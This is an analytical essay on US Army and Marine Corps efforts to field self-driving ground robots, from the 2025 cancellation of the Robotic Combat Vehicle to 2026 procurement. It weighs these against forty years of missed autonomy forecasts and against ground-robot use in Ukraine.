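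In early March 2025 companies heard that Textron's Ripsaw M3 had won the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) competition, but the Army never signed the contract. On 1 May Major General Glenn Dean wrote in an internal email that "RCV will stop development", according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told the Army Secretary that the decision was "a real mistake" (Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*). The program ended about two years before the planned production decision, when the Army would have formally judged whether the vehicle was good enough.

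Three months later the Army asked industry for a cheaper robot, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle. Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) reports that the vehicle had to cost less than $650,000, carry more than 2,200 pounds and reach 25 miles an hour (40 kilometres an hour) off road, with a range of at least 140 miles. Soldiers would control it by "basic teleoperation", but it would also have software for driving between waypoints, following a leader and standing guard.

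That is a modest list for a vehicle meant to keep up with armored brigades. Following a leader leaves most of the route-finding to the leader's driver, and a sentry may not need to move at all. Only waypoint driving could require much cross-country autonomy, and how much depends on the distance between waypoints. The reported characteristics don't include a limit on how often a person may intervene. The required range, about 225 kilometres, would have been a convenient basis for one. Covering that distance off road without help would show, with 80% confidence, that a vehicle averages at least 140 kilometres between interventions.

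The Army wanted prototypes for a "limited operational assessment" that would inform a production decision, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*. By October 2026 companies were offering it even simpler vehicles. *AUSA 2026* (Cazalet, 2026) describes an Army trade show full of "skateboards", wheeled robots with a flat deck that can carry almost any load. AM General had built one on a Humvee chassis.

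### Why the Army stopped the RCV

A few days after Dean's email, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll explained the decision on the podcast *The Army’s Upcoming Transformation, with Secretary Driscoll and Gen. George* (Driscoll, George and Evans, 2025). He called the concept "incredibly important" but said, "The problem is cost." He argued that even the United States could not keep buying machines that cost a couple of million dollars when an enemy could destroy them with an $800 drone. On another podcast he called the RCV "awesome" but said, "The math doesn't work" (Breaking Defense, *Army secretary says it will be ‘success’ if prime contractor dies*, 2025).

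The evidence that price mattered is strong. An Army source separately told Breaking Defense that the service did not want to depend on one vendor and "pay almost $3 million per copy". The Army then capped the replacement's price at less than a quarter of that. Cazalet adds that the Army came to prefer wheels to tracks, probably because wheeled vehicles are cheaper to buy and maintain. The first vehicle the program planned was expendable, so a $3 million robot was a strange result.

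Driscoll's drone comparison is less convincing as a separate reason. A $650,000 robot still costs more than 800 times as much as the drone, so the comparison alone would rule out the replacement too. Whether a vehicle is worth its price depends on how many missions it completes before the enemy destroys it. A $3 million vehicle has to complete about 4.6 times as many missions as a $650,000 one to cost the same per mission, and Driscoll did not estimate how many either would complete. In the email that ended the RCV, Dean also wrote that the Army wanted to speed up a new version of the Abrams tank and a replacement for the Bradley infantry vehicle, both of which will surely cost more than an RCV. So the Army did not conclude from cheap drones that it should stop buying expensive vehicles, although it may accept a higher price to protect a crew.

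Budget pressure probably explains the timing. A service official said that Army leaders had picked the RCV to be cut in an exercise to move 8% of the budget to higher priorities. They did so at about the time Textron won, roughly two months before Driscoll's interviews. The Army also ended purchases of Humvees and Joint Light Tactical Vehicles and stopped the M10 Booker light tank, all of which have human drivers, so the RCV's cancellation is little evidence that its driving software was bad. Still, budget pressure doesn't explain why Army leaders cut the RCV rather than other programs, and disappointment with its software may have made that choice easier.

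There is no direct evidence that weak autonomy caused the cancellation. Dean had complained six months earlier about how often soldiers had to step in, but Driscoll and General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, did not cite the problem as a reason. The Army could also have kept the vehicle despite weak autonomy. It was developing the vehicle and its software as separate programs, so it could have replaced the software alone, and it expected soldiers to teleoperate the first RCVs most of the time.

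But weak autonomy could have contributed indirectly. In the 2024 trial at Fort Irwin, it took five soldiers to run two robots. If one soldier could have managed four, $3 million apiece might have looked like a better price. Driscoll's explanation and Dean's complaint are therefore compatible, and the Army may have had both in mind.

Suppose there was a 90% chance that the Army would cancel the RCV if its software drove badly, and a 70% chance that it would cancel because of the price even if the software drove well. An observer who had thought good and bad software equally likely should then raise the chance of bad software from 50% to 56% after the cancellation. Both starting percentages are guesses, but the result will be similar whenever the Army had other strong reasons to cancel. Dean's complaint in November 2024 is much better evidence about the software, because it was about the driving.

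### The end of the Army's own software

The Army's decision to drop its own driving software, RTK, is more relevant to autonomy. Dean wrote when he stopped the RCV that the future of the robotic software program was "unknown", and the Army had abandoned RTK by December 2025.

The Army had reasons other than performance to drop it. According to Congressional Research Service (2024), the Senate Armed Services Committee was concerned that the Army was still paying for government software. Companies had complained that the Army was assembling its own robot piece by piece, without a clear plan for buying the radios and payloads. Driscoll, who came from venture capital, openly preferred commercial products. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that he did not want to create "an RTK for the sky" for aerial drones. He said the Army would show companies its plans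 for a common software architecture in January 2026, partly to avoid building RTK again.

Dropping RTK is consistent with the vendors' claim that commercial software drives better, but the Army has not published a side-by-side test.

### The squad-vehicle evaluation

Through its $15.5 million UxS effort, the Army wanted "to assess the reliability of commercial autonomy", said Colonel Ken Bernier, the project manager (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI were to automate the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light, open truck, and soldiers would evaluate the prototypes in May 2026.

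The Army dropped the squad vehicle within a month. In September it told the three companies to bring vehicles of their choice, and said it would judge their software directly against military missions. A spokesperson attributed the change to evolving technology and a growing range of autonomous systems. An industry official suggested other reasons, including possible safety risks, the small size of the contracts and "underlying deficiencies" that made the squad vehicle a poor candidate (Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs*).

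Letting companies choose their vehicles was probably good for finding a useful robot, but it made the effort a worse test of software. If three programs had driven the same truck, differences in how often a human had to intervene would have come mostly from the software and its sensors. If one company brings a buggy with soft suspension and another a heavy six-wheeler, their results also depend on tires, ground clearance and weight. The Army could have corrected for this by having a human drive each vehicle over the course.

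No public account clearly confirms that the May 2026 evaluation took place, and the Army does not appear to have published any findings. This doesn't mean that the software failed. The Army may be waiting for the three 16-month contracts to finish, at about the end of 2026. It may also have combined the evaluation with something else, since Miller said in December 2025 that the Army would compare the three companies with other vendors across "a bunch of tasks".

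Overland AI did take vehicles to a similar exercise. According to Breaking Defense's *Army taps three companies to take ISVs unmanned*, the original plan was for its vehicles to spend six months with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division at Fort Polk, Louisiana, including a rotation at a combat training center. Boots later told Seck that the company had provided vehicles to the 82nd Airborne Division for six months around a rotation at Fort Polk. That matches the plan's place and duration but not its division. The rotation was over by early April, and the company did not link the rotation to the squad-vehicle effort in its announcement.

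That announcement, ASDNews' *Overland AI completes successful deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026), gives more distances than most. Four ULTRAs worked with the brigade for a month, by day and night. On one mission, soldiers sent an ULTRA 8 kilometres to resupply a sniper team and used a second as a decoy. On another, three ULTRAs travelled 12 kilometres to help move a command post. The company says the vehicles cut resupply times by about half, but does not say what it compared those times with.

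The announcement doesn't include the number of takeovers. If the three vehicles drove their 12 kilometres without any, the combined 36 kilometres would give 80% confidence that they average at least 22 kilometres between interventions. Even that would be generous, because vehicles driving the same route together meet the same obstacles. A vehicle that needs help every 10 kilometres on average would finish the 8-kilometre resupply run unaided 45% of the time. The rotation is decent evidence that infantry can use the vehicles in a mock battle, but it doesn't provide the reliability figure Bernier wanted.

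### What the Marine Corps bought

The Marine Corps contract of June 2026 is better evidence for the vendors than another prototype award would be, because it pays for production. Defense Daily's *Overland Nabs $20 Million Award To Produce Autonomous Resupply Vehicles* gives the exact value as $19.7 million. That price covers driving and control software, spare parts and services as well as the vehicles. The order may be larger than the "about a dozen" vehicles Boots mentioned to Seck, because DefenseScoop's *Overland AI lands Pentagon contract to produce autonomous ground vehicles* quotes him as saying "more than a dozen".

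The vehicles will carry supplies for the Marine Air Defense Integrated System, a pair of crewed trucks with sensors, cannons and missiles for shooting down drones and aircraft. Boots said a user tells the vehicle where to go and it makes its own decisions on the way, though an operator can take control at any time. Public accounts of the contract do not include a required terrain, speed or failure rate. The Marine program manager, Joe Klocek, said in the company's announcement that the vehicles would extend the reach and lethality of air defense units (Breaking Defense, *Overland AI nets Marine Corps autonomous ground vehicle contract*, 2026), but he did not discuss how well they drive.

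Resupplying trucks is also a fairly undemanding first job. The trucks have human drivers, so a supply vehicle can often use ground that another vehicle has just crossed. A vehicle that needs help every 10 kilometres on average will complete a 5-kilometre trip unaided 61% of the time. On the other trips, the Marines can steer it remotely if they have a link. They could reasonably want such a vehicle for resupply, even though it would be a poor scout.

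The contract works out to about $1.5 million per vehicle if it covers 13 vehicles, or just under $1 million if it covers 20. Some of the money pays for software and support, but the whole sum would buy 30 vehicles at the Army's $650,000 cap. Boots and colleagues expect the cost to fall substantially with larger orders.

The size and funding of the order suggest that the Marines are still trying the vehicles out. The money came from a Pentagon fund that helps promising prototypes into production, so the Marine Corps may have risked little of its own budget. Boots and colleagues note that the Marines and other military customers can add money to the agreement, and that the Marine Corps requested $1.2 billion for ground-based air defense in fiscal 2027. The contract equals 1.6% of that request, which is for air defense in general rather than autonomous vehicles. A second order after Marines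 had used the vehicles for a year would be much better evidence that the vehicles work.

Overland AI's claim to be the first ground autonomy company to lead a production contract applies only to prime contractors. Its rival Forterra won a share in a $92 million Marine Corps production deal earlier in June, according to GeekWire, but as a supplier to Oshkosh Defense. Neither the larger size of that deal nor Overland AI's position as prime contractor shows which company's software drives better.

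Vendors can fairly reply that the Marines know more than the public. Overland AI says it has taken part in tests with DARPA, the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations forces, and those customers may have logs of every takeover. If several informed buyers keep choosing the same company, its software is probably among the best available. But the best software may still need help every few kilometres. Suppose the chance of such an order was 80% if the vehicles needed help every 142 kilometres and 50% if they needed it every 10. An observer who had thought the two figures equally likely should now put the chance of the 142-kilometre figure at 62%. The RCV's cancellation justified a slightly smaller change in the other direction, and both changes are small.

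### Six vendors for infantry resupply

The Army's own next purchase may be larger. In April 2026 it asked industry for a UGV to cover the "last tactical mile", the dangerous final stretch between support units and soldiers at the front. The vehicle would bring supplies to platoons and companies and carry wounded soldiers back. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that in August the Army selected Maren-Go, Overland AI, Forterra, Hendrick's Motorsports, American Rheinmetall and HDT. The Army expected to complete the contracts within weeks.

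Each company will deliver four prototypes, or 24 in all, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*. Overland AI is offering ULTRA, and American Rheinmetall is offering its Mission Master with its own driving software. An Army unit will put the vehicles through an operational assessment in early 2027, before the Army decides on production. The Army would have less need to pay six companies if it were confident in one company's software, although it also wants competition to keep the price down.

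Soldier Systems' *US Army Seeks Unmanned Ground Vehicle for “Last Tactical Mile”* publicly describes the requirement, with more on autonomy than the Marine contract. The vehicle "must" be capable of both teleoperation and autonomous navigation. It "should" operate autonomously across diverse terrains and navigate on and off road, including without GPS. In military requirements, "should" usually marks a preference that a company can fail to meet and still win the contract. A vehicle that drives itself along tracks but needs a remote driver in the woods might therefore qualify. The description doesn't specify a speed, a distance or a permitted number of interventions.

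Casualty evacuation is the most demanding part. The Army wants the vehicle to carry at least two wounded soldiers autonomously to a collection point without hurting them further. On a 2-kilometre trip, a vehicle that needs help every 10 kilometres on average has an 18% chance of needing it with wounded soldiers aboard. Cutting that chance to 1% would require an average of about 200 kilometres between interventions. A unit would need to know the risk before deciding whether to use the vehicle, and it might accept 18% if the alternative was to send four soldiers with a stretcher under fire.

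These notices are often loosely worded. Harper reported that GroundBreaker 1 called for autonomous obstacle avoidance, but a summary of the notice, the Department of War's *Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGV) for GroundBreaker 1 Demonstration*, says "manual or autonomous obstacle avoidance". Under that wording, a company could enter a vehicle that relies on a soldier to steer it around every obstacle.

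### What the Army plans and what it spends

The Army now runs most of this work through an office called Capability Program Executive Mission Autonomy. In the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing, the office says it will adopt industry products where it can, adapt them if necessary and develop its own only if it must. It has assigned teams to three divisions, including the 1st Cavalry Division, which is working on reconnaissance and breaching, and the 25th Infantry Division, which is working on resupply and casualty evacuation. The briefing lists "Robust/Reliable" among the office's principles for what soldiers should experience but gives no definition or number.

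Two more prototype efforts began in August 2026. One, Project Sustainment, is for medium-sized vehicles that carry supplies close to the front but not all the way to it. Molinelli (2026), in *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, reports that five companies have 18-month contracts and that units should begin testing between January and March 2027. For the other, an engineering effort that includes breaching, the Army chose Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*. Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, reports that the Army also plans to try supply robots at a cold-weather event at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. Snow and frozen ground would be useful test conditions because most of the vehicles have driven in deserts and on training ranges.

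Rasch's plan to try out two platoons of robots in late 2026 is less certain. It was part of the Human Machine Integrated Formation effort, and Miller said in December 2025 that the Army had not yet decided which parts of that effort to keep. If the Army cancelled the trial, that would be weak evidence of bad software, just as the RCV's cancellation was.

Contract values are public for only some of these purchases. Two of the smaller awards went to Overland AI and Neya Systems. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles* reports that Overland AI won $2 million to supply the 1st Cavalry Division. Seapower Magazine's *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026) reports that Neya won $5.9 million to deliver robotic fuel carriers, under a contract that covers boats as well as ground vehicles. In August the Army opened a Pacific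 resupply competition that also includes aircraft and boats and offers up to $2 million for follow-on contracts, according to the U.S. Army's *G-TEAD USARPAC ACE 27-01*.

| Purchase | Published value | Vehicles | Public requirement for autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army squad-vehicle effort, August 2025 | $15.5 million for three companies | Not published | Perform relevant missions |
| Oshkosh and Forterra for the Marines, June 2026 | $92 million | Not published | Not published |
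| Overland AI for the Marines, June 2026 | $19.7 million | About a dozen or more | Not published |
| Infantry Last Tactical Mile, August 2026 | Not published | 24 prototypes | Autonomous navigation; off road and without GPS preferred |
| Project Sustainment, August 2026 | Not published | Not published | Deliver supplies along dangerous routes |
| Neya Systems, November 2026 | $5.9 million | Not published | Not published |

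These contracts don't show the Army's total budget for ground autonomy, and the February briefing gives no budget figures. For comparison, the Army requested $726 million for small aerial drones in fiscal 2026, plus $56 million for research, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?*. The squad-vehicle effort and the 1st Cavalry award together come to $17.5 million, or about 2.4% of the $726 million. The Army is certainly spending more than $17.5 million on ground robots, since the values of its latest three efforts are unpublished, but nothing announced so far is on the scale of its drone purchases.

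Small contracts limit how many vehicles soldiers will have in 2027, but the Army needs only a few to measure how well they drive themselves. Four prototypes could complete the 609-kilometre test, which allows two interventions, by driving about 152 kilometres each, or roughly ten hours per vehicle. The Army could repeat the test for all six vendors during the assessment in early 2027.

It is less clear whether the Army will have to publish a standard. George said in the May 2025 podcast that the Army should not use the term "program of record" for autonomous systems because they change constantly, so the absence of a program of record is poor evidence that the software is immature. But a minimum distance between interventions would normally appear in an approved requirement, and the Army could buy hundreds of these vehicles under flexible agreements without ever publicly setting that minimum.

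## How earlier forecasts turned out

Since 1983, people have been setting dates for military vehicles that drive themselves cross-country, and skeptics cite the results as a reason to distrust today's dates. Developers usually met their goals for demonstrations but mostly missed the dates for giving soldiers a working vehicle. Sometimes the software was not good enough, and sometimes the money ran out or the Army changed its plans.

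### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA planned an eight-wheeled test vehicle, the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV). It was meant to drive cross-country at up to 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989, and to reach 80 km/h on roads by 1990. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who set the targets, had asked computer vision researchers what was realistic and found their answers too cautious. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he "sort of added twenty percent" and compromised when the researchers objected.

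The ALV met its first off-road goal. In August 1987 it made the first autonomous cross-country drive guided by sensors, and in about a year of trials it reached 3.5 to 5 kilometres an hour, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). A person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 kilometres an hour. The ALV completed about 75% of its runs, which were several kilometres long. If the runs averaged 3 kilometres, it travelled about 10 kilometres between failures, which would be respectable even now. But the ALV could reliably detect only obstacles at least 2 to 3 feet high, and the team had chosen routes without smaller ones.

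Demonstrations gradually took over the project. The contractor, Martin Marietta, sometimes began preparing six months ahead. The Good Science Project reports that for one demonstration it used obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the chosen road but failed in a parking lot. In November 1987 the ALV averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, 4 km/h above the goal. A review panel arrived the next day, and one member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the program as "too much demo-driven", according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002). DARPA cancelled the program in April 1988. One officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white, and the Army had shown little interest because it had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle.

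DARPA therefore stopped the ALV before its later deadlines. Other vehicles eventually reached its target speeds. ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon neural network trained to steer using examples of a person driving, steered a vehicle on roads at more than 80 kilometres an hour in 1991, one year after the target date. Off road, vehicles in a successor program, Demo II, reached 10.8 kilometres an hour by 1996, seven years after the target date, but only on grass with obstacles at least a metre high.

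### Demo III and a published intervention rate

The Army's next program, Demo III, had a more ambitious goal. Shoemaker (1998) described small vehicles that would drive off road at up to 32 kilometres an hour by day and 16 at night by summer 2001. Sheehy (2000) reported in *Robotic Vehicles Scout Out Future* that by November 2000 the daytime goal was 40, due in fall 2001, and wrote that robots might do many of a front-line soldier's tasks by the latter part of the decade. An engineer on the program told Sheehy that ditches were still a problem, and that the team had moved the sensors up and back to see into them better.

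In 2002 and 2003 the Army Research Laboratory tested experimental vehicles of this kind on desert and snow-covered courses. The Pentagon's test office reported for fiscal 2004, in *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, that a person had to intervene about once every 2 kilometres, or every 20 minutes. By day the vehicles drove at only a quarter of the speed of crewed ones.

Two kilometres in 20 minutes is an average of 6 kilometres an hour, but Demo III's speed goal was a maximum, so this doesn't prove that it missed the goal. A vehicle that needs help every 2 kilometres on average, however, would complete a 15-kilometre scouting run unaided about once in 1,800 attempts. The Army and its vendors have not published how often today's vehicles need help, although the Pentagon published such a figure more than twenty years ago.

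### The goal that Congress set for 2015

In the defense act for fiscal 2001 (Public Law 106–398), the U.S. Congress set a goal that one-third of "operational ground combat vehicles" be unmanned by 2015. Within two years, the National Research Council described the goal as a mandate covering one-third of all future Army systems. It is probably the most famous missed date in the field, but the way Congress defined the terms makes it poor evidence about driving software.

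The goal of having a third of the fleet uncrewed by 2015 was for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so the Army could have met it with teleoperated vehicles and none that drove themselves. Congress applied the goal only to vehicles bought through Future Combat Systems (FCS), the Army's plan for a new force of crewed vehicles, drones and robots. The Pentagon cancelled FCS in 2009, before the Army had fielded any of the program's combat vehicles, so the fleet covered by the goal did not exist in 2015.

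### The robots of Future Combat Systems

The Army hoped to field FCS as early as 2010. In 2004 it planned to buy up to 1,215 backpack-sized robots, about 1,200 load carriers weighing 5,000 to 7,000 pounds, and 675 larger scouting and fighting robots. These larger robots would cost about $5 million each before weapons, or $3.4 billion in all. The trade journalist Keller wrote in *The time has come for military ground robots* that FCS and the wish to protect soldiers were building momentum "like never before" for buying UGVs in large numbers.

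The Pentagon's testers were less sure. They wrote that the biggest challenge for the two larger classes was keeping up with troops over rugged, diverse terrain, and that prototypes would not be ready for testing until fiscal 2008 or 2009. Soldiers were already using the small robots to explore caves in Afghanistan and deal with bombs, but mostly steered them by remote control.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended FCS mainly because of its cost and because he doubted that its lightly armored crewed vehicles suited the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army had dropped the remaining large robots by the end of 2011. Poor driving software did not cause the cancellation, but it would probably have delayed the robots anyway, because an intervention every 2 kilometres in 2003 left a lot to fix by 2010.

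### The 2002 estimates

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, made the most careful forecast of the period. Its committee invented four example vehicles and estimated when the technology for each could reach readiness level 6, a prototype working in a relevant environment. It estimated fiscal 2005 for Searcher, a small teleoperated robot; 2009 for Donkey, a supply carrier; 2015 for Wingman, which would accompany crewed vehicles; and 2025 for Hunter-Killer, a team of armed robots. The committee called these dates optimistic. It had assumed that the work would be sufficiently funded and that every technical gap, including the risky ones, would be closed on time.

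Searcher was roughly on time, judging by the robots in Afghanistan. Donkey had to detect and avoid obstacles, including ditches, at 40 kilometres an hour by day or night. RACER's light vehicles came close in Texas in 2023, when they reached 48 kilometres an hour and did equally well in the dark. Byron Boots rated his team's prototype at level 5 to 6 that year. If that counts as achieving Donkey's off-road driving, it arrived about 14 years late. Wingman had to avoid obstacles at 100 kilometres an hour and Hunter-Killer at 120. No public result shows a military vehicle doing either across open country.

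The committee's warnings have proved more accurate than its predicted dates. It wrote that without progress in perception each vehicle might need four or more people to operate and maintain it, and that ratios near one person per vehicle were unlikely before 2025 (National Research Council). In August 2025 Lieutenant General Rasch was still asking how to avoid needing four operators for one robot. The committee also found that technology tested in good weather, on known ground and with the difficult obstacles removed was much less ready for war than it looked.

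### Driverless convoys

Robotic trucks that follow a leader have an easier job than scouts. The Army planned to demonstrate robotic followers in fiscal 2006, on and off roads, up to 24 hours behind the leader (National Research Council). In 2014, the Army and Lockheed Martin demonstrated a robotic convoy at Fort Hood. That year, an Army acquisition official named Donohue said that "most of the technologies we need" for certain autonomous missions were mature and that car makers were already selling some of them (RoboticsTomorrow, *Army researchers envision future robots*, 2014).

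Ten years later the Army's convoy trucks in Saudi Arabia were stopping for speed bumps and bridges, with a safety driver in each one. This is the clearest technical failure among the old programs, since the trucks were on highways and the Army had kept paying for the software. But the Army had also been slow to decide what it wanted from ground robots. According to the *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012), Senate staff noted in a report on the fiscal 2012 defense bill that Army leaders were still determining their requirements.

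The table separates the causes. If a program ended before its deadline, the outcome listed is the date when another vehicle did what the forecast described.

| Forecast | Promise | Due | Outcome | Main cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 1983 | ALV drives off road at 5 km/h | 1987 | Met on selected routes | None |
| DARPA, 1983 | ALV drives off road at 10 km/h | 1989 | Demo II reached 10.8 km/h by 1996 | Cancellation, then technology |
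| DARPA, 1983 | ALV drives on roads at 80 km/h | 1990 | ALVINN did so in 1991 | Cancellation |
| Army, 1998–2000 | Demo III reaches 32, then 40 km/h off road | 2001 | Later tests: about 6 km/h on average, help every 2 km | Technology |
| Congress, 2000 | One-third of FCS combat vehicles uncrewed | 2015 | No FCS fleet existed | Cancellation |
| Army, early 2000s | FCS fields large robots | About 2010 | Cancelled from 2009 | Cost and changed requirements; technology also late |
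| National Research Council, 2002 | Donkey at level 6 | Fiscal 2009 | RACER came close in 2023 | Technology; no settled requirement |
| National Research Council, 2002 | Wingman at level 6 | Fiscal 2015 | Not shown publicly | Technology; no settled requirement |
| National Research Council, 2002 | Hunter-Killer at level 6 | Fiscal 2025 | Not shown publicly | Technology; no settled requirement |
| Army official, 2014 | Technology "mature" for some missions | Already | Convoy trucks still had safety drivers in 2024 | Technology |

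### Forecasting from similar projects

Forecasters who look only at the current project tend to believe its schedule. Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, starts instead with similar past projects. The forecaster works out how often they succeeded, or how late they were, and uses that as a first estimate. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for whatever is different this time.

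It is hard to choose which past programs to compare a new one with. Suppose the question is whether the Army's next program will put a large self-driving vehicle into regular service. The obvious comparisons are the FCS robots, the robotic convoys and the RCV, which was due in fiscal 2028. None of the three succeeded. A common formula for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next program a one-in-five chance of success.

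The ALV's record is a reasonable comparison group if the question is instead whether a vehicle will pass its next demonstration. The ALV passed all four of its main road demonstrations between 1985 and 1987, and the same formula gives five chances in six. The same forty years of history can therefore support both a vendor's confidence about the next exercise and a general's doubts about equipping a brigade.

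Forecast dates were also further off for driving off road than for driving on roads. DARPA allowed six years for driving off road at 10 kilometres an hour, and developers took 13. The National Research Council allowed seven years for Donkey, and something like it took 21. For roads, DARPA allowed seven years for driving at 80 kilometres an hour, and it took eight. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, eight years later.

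A company might promise at the end of 2026 that ordinary soldiers will have robust cross-country vehicles in two years. If that promise is late in the same proportion as the off-road forecasts, soldiers will get the vehicles between early 2031 and the end of 2032. If it is late in the same proportion as the road forecasts, they will get them between spring 2029 and early 2030. These estimates rest on only four cases, all of them goals that somebody eventually reached. They understate how late forecasts tend to be because they leave out goals that nobody reached, such as the FCS robots.

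### Robotaxis and recent AI forecasts

Optimists have a good reason to prefer the road forecasts, which missed many dates for a technology that eventually worked. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon took a minivan from Washington, D.C., to San Diego. Software steered it for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, according to The Robot Report, while people worked the pedals. Driverless taxis reached the public 25 years later. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

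But some of Waymo's competitors did not survive. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. Waymo also maps a city in detail before offering rides there and keeps its cars on roads, advantages that a scout vehicle will not have. Some of its recent trouble came where a road's normal layout had changed. In November 2026 it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after several cars entered a construction closure in California. A scout vehicle crossing open country in a war would have no normal layout to rely on.

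Waymo also has far more driving to learn from than off-road developers do. Its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, while the vehicles in DARPA's Texas experiment covered a little over 150 miles. Off-road developers have driven much more than 150 miles in total, but nobody has suggested that their total is close to Waymo's.

The record of AI forecasts in general supports the optimists. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) and the public had expected much too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached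 94% by September.

This is a weaker guide to ground vehicles than to software. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and a computer can check each answer, but a vehicle that misjudges a ditch may need towing and repairs before it can try again. Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Company leaders make the boldest claims about ground vehicles, so if the same pattern holds, Boots's forecast is a little early and most of his critics' forecasts are too late.

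### What is new this time

Supporters of the current companies say three things have changed: software now learns to judge terrain from data, sensors and computers are much cheaper, and private investors are funding the work.

Learned perception is the most important change, although it isn't entirely new. Demo II used neural networks only to follow roads. Off road, it detected obstacles by their shape, so clumps of grass registered as barriers. In 2002 the National Research Council saw "significant uncertainty" about whether machine learning would ever solve problems like this one. Since then, Jiao and colleagues have eliminated needless stops on their test route by adding a learned model to the older kind of software. The earlier off-road programs therefore lacked something that now works, at least in small trials.

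Driving systems that learn from examples still have trouble when terrain no longer looks as it did in training. An early network that had learned to follow a road between tall grass had trouble after somebody cut the grass and it turned brown. Stuart Young's one-day retraining addresses the same problem.

Cheap, capable sensors and computers removed an obstacle that stopped the programs of the 1980s and 1990s, but they did not solve the whole problem. The ALV's laser scanner produced two images a second and had a range of 20 metres, barely enough to stop from 40 kilometres an hour on loose ground. Its computers managed about 100 million instructions a second. No software could have made the vehicle fast with that hardware. The National Research Council cited a projection that computers would have enough power for average human driving by 2011, but the Army's convoy software still struggled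 with speed bumps in 2024, even though the trucks already had the benefit of better hardware.

Lack of money did limit the ALV, whose first phase cost a little over $13 million, but FCS had ample funding. Private investment helps mainly by letting a company keep working after the Army cancels a program. Overland AI and Forterra outlived the RCV, whereas Martin Marietta stopped work on the ALV within a year of DARPA losing interest. Investors can also lose patience, as they did with the robotaxi companies.

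None of the three changes gives engineers a firm requirement. The Army had none for a robotic combat vehicle in 1988, had not defined one for the FCS robots in 2002, and was still working on its requirements for ground robots a decade later. In its public notices in 2026, it still doesn't state how often a vehicle may need help. Without such a number, engineers can't know when they have finished, and a new general can easily decide that the Army wanted something else.

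### How far the record can take a forecaster

The record justifies adding several years to any predicted date for equipping ordinary units, and more if the Army has not settled what it wants. It also suggests that a successful demonstration is mainly a sign that the next demonstration will succeed. Earlier failures don't show that vehicles will keep failing, because several programs ended when they lost funding or plans changed, before anyone could find out whether the vehicles would work.

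The record also can't show how close the present software is to succeeding. A critic could have recited much the same list of broken promises in 1995, when the minivan crossed America and a public robotaxi service was 25 years away, as in 2019, when it was one year away. How often test drivers took over from the software would have been far more informative. Waymo told California regulators that its test drivers had taken over about once every 13,000 miles in 2019.

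## Whether ground robots are useful without autonomous driving

Ground robots have become useful on a large scale in Ukraine with very little autonomous driving. People drove nearly all the missions by remote control. Boots and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the war had "ended whatever debate remained over whether this technology matters". That is true if "this technology" means ground robots, but their previous sentence was about ground autonomy, for which the war provides much less evidence.

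### What the robots do in Ukraine

Ukraine's Ministry of Defense counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 25,136 in August and 31,769 in November, or more than a thousand a day. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that almost every brigade now has a company or battalion of ground robots. Russian attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary trucks, so robots carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back. Most missions are simple supply runs, but robots also scout, lay and clear mines, and launch drones.

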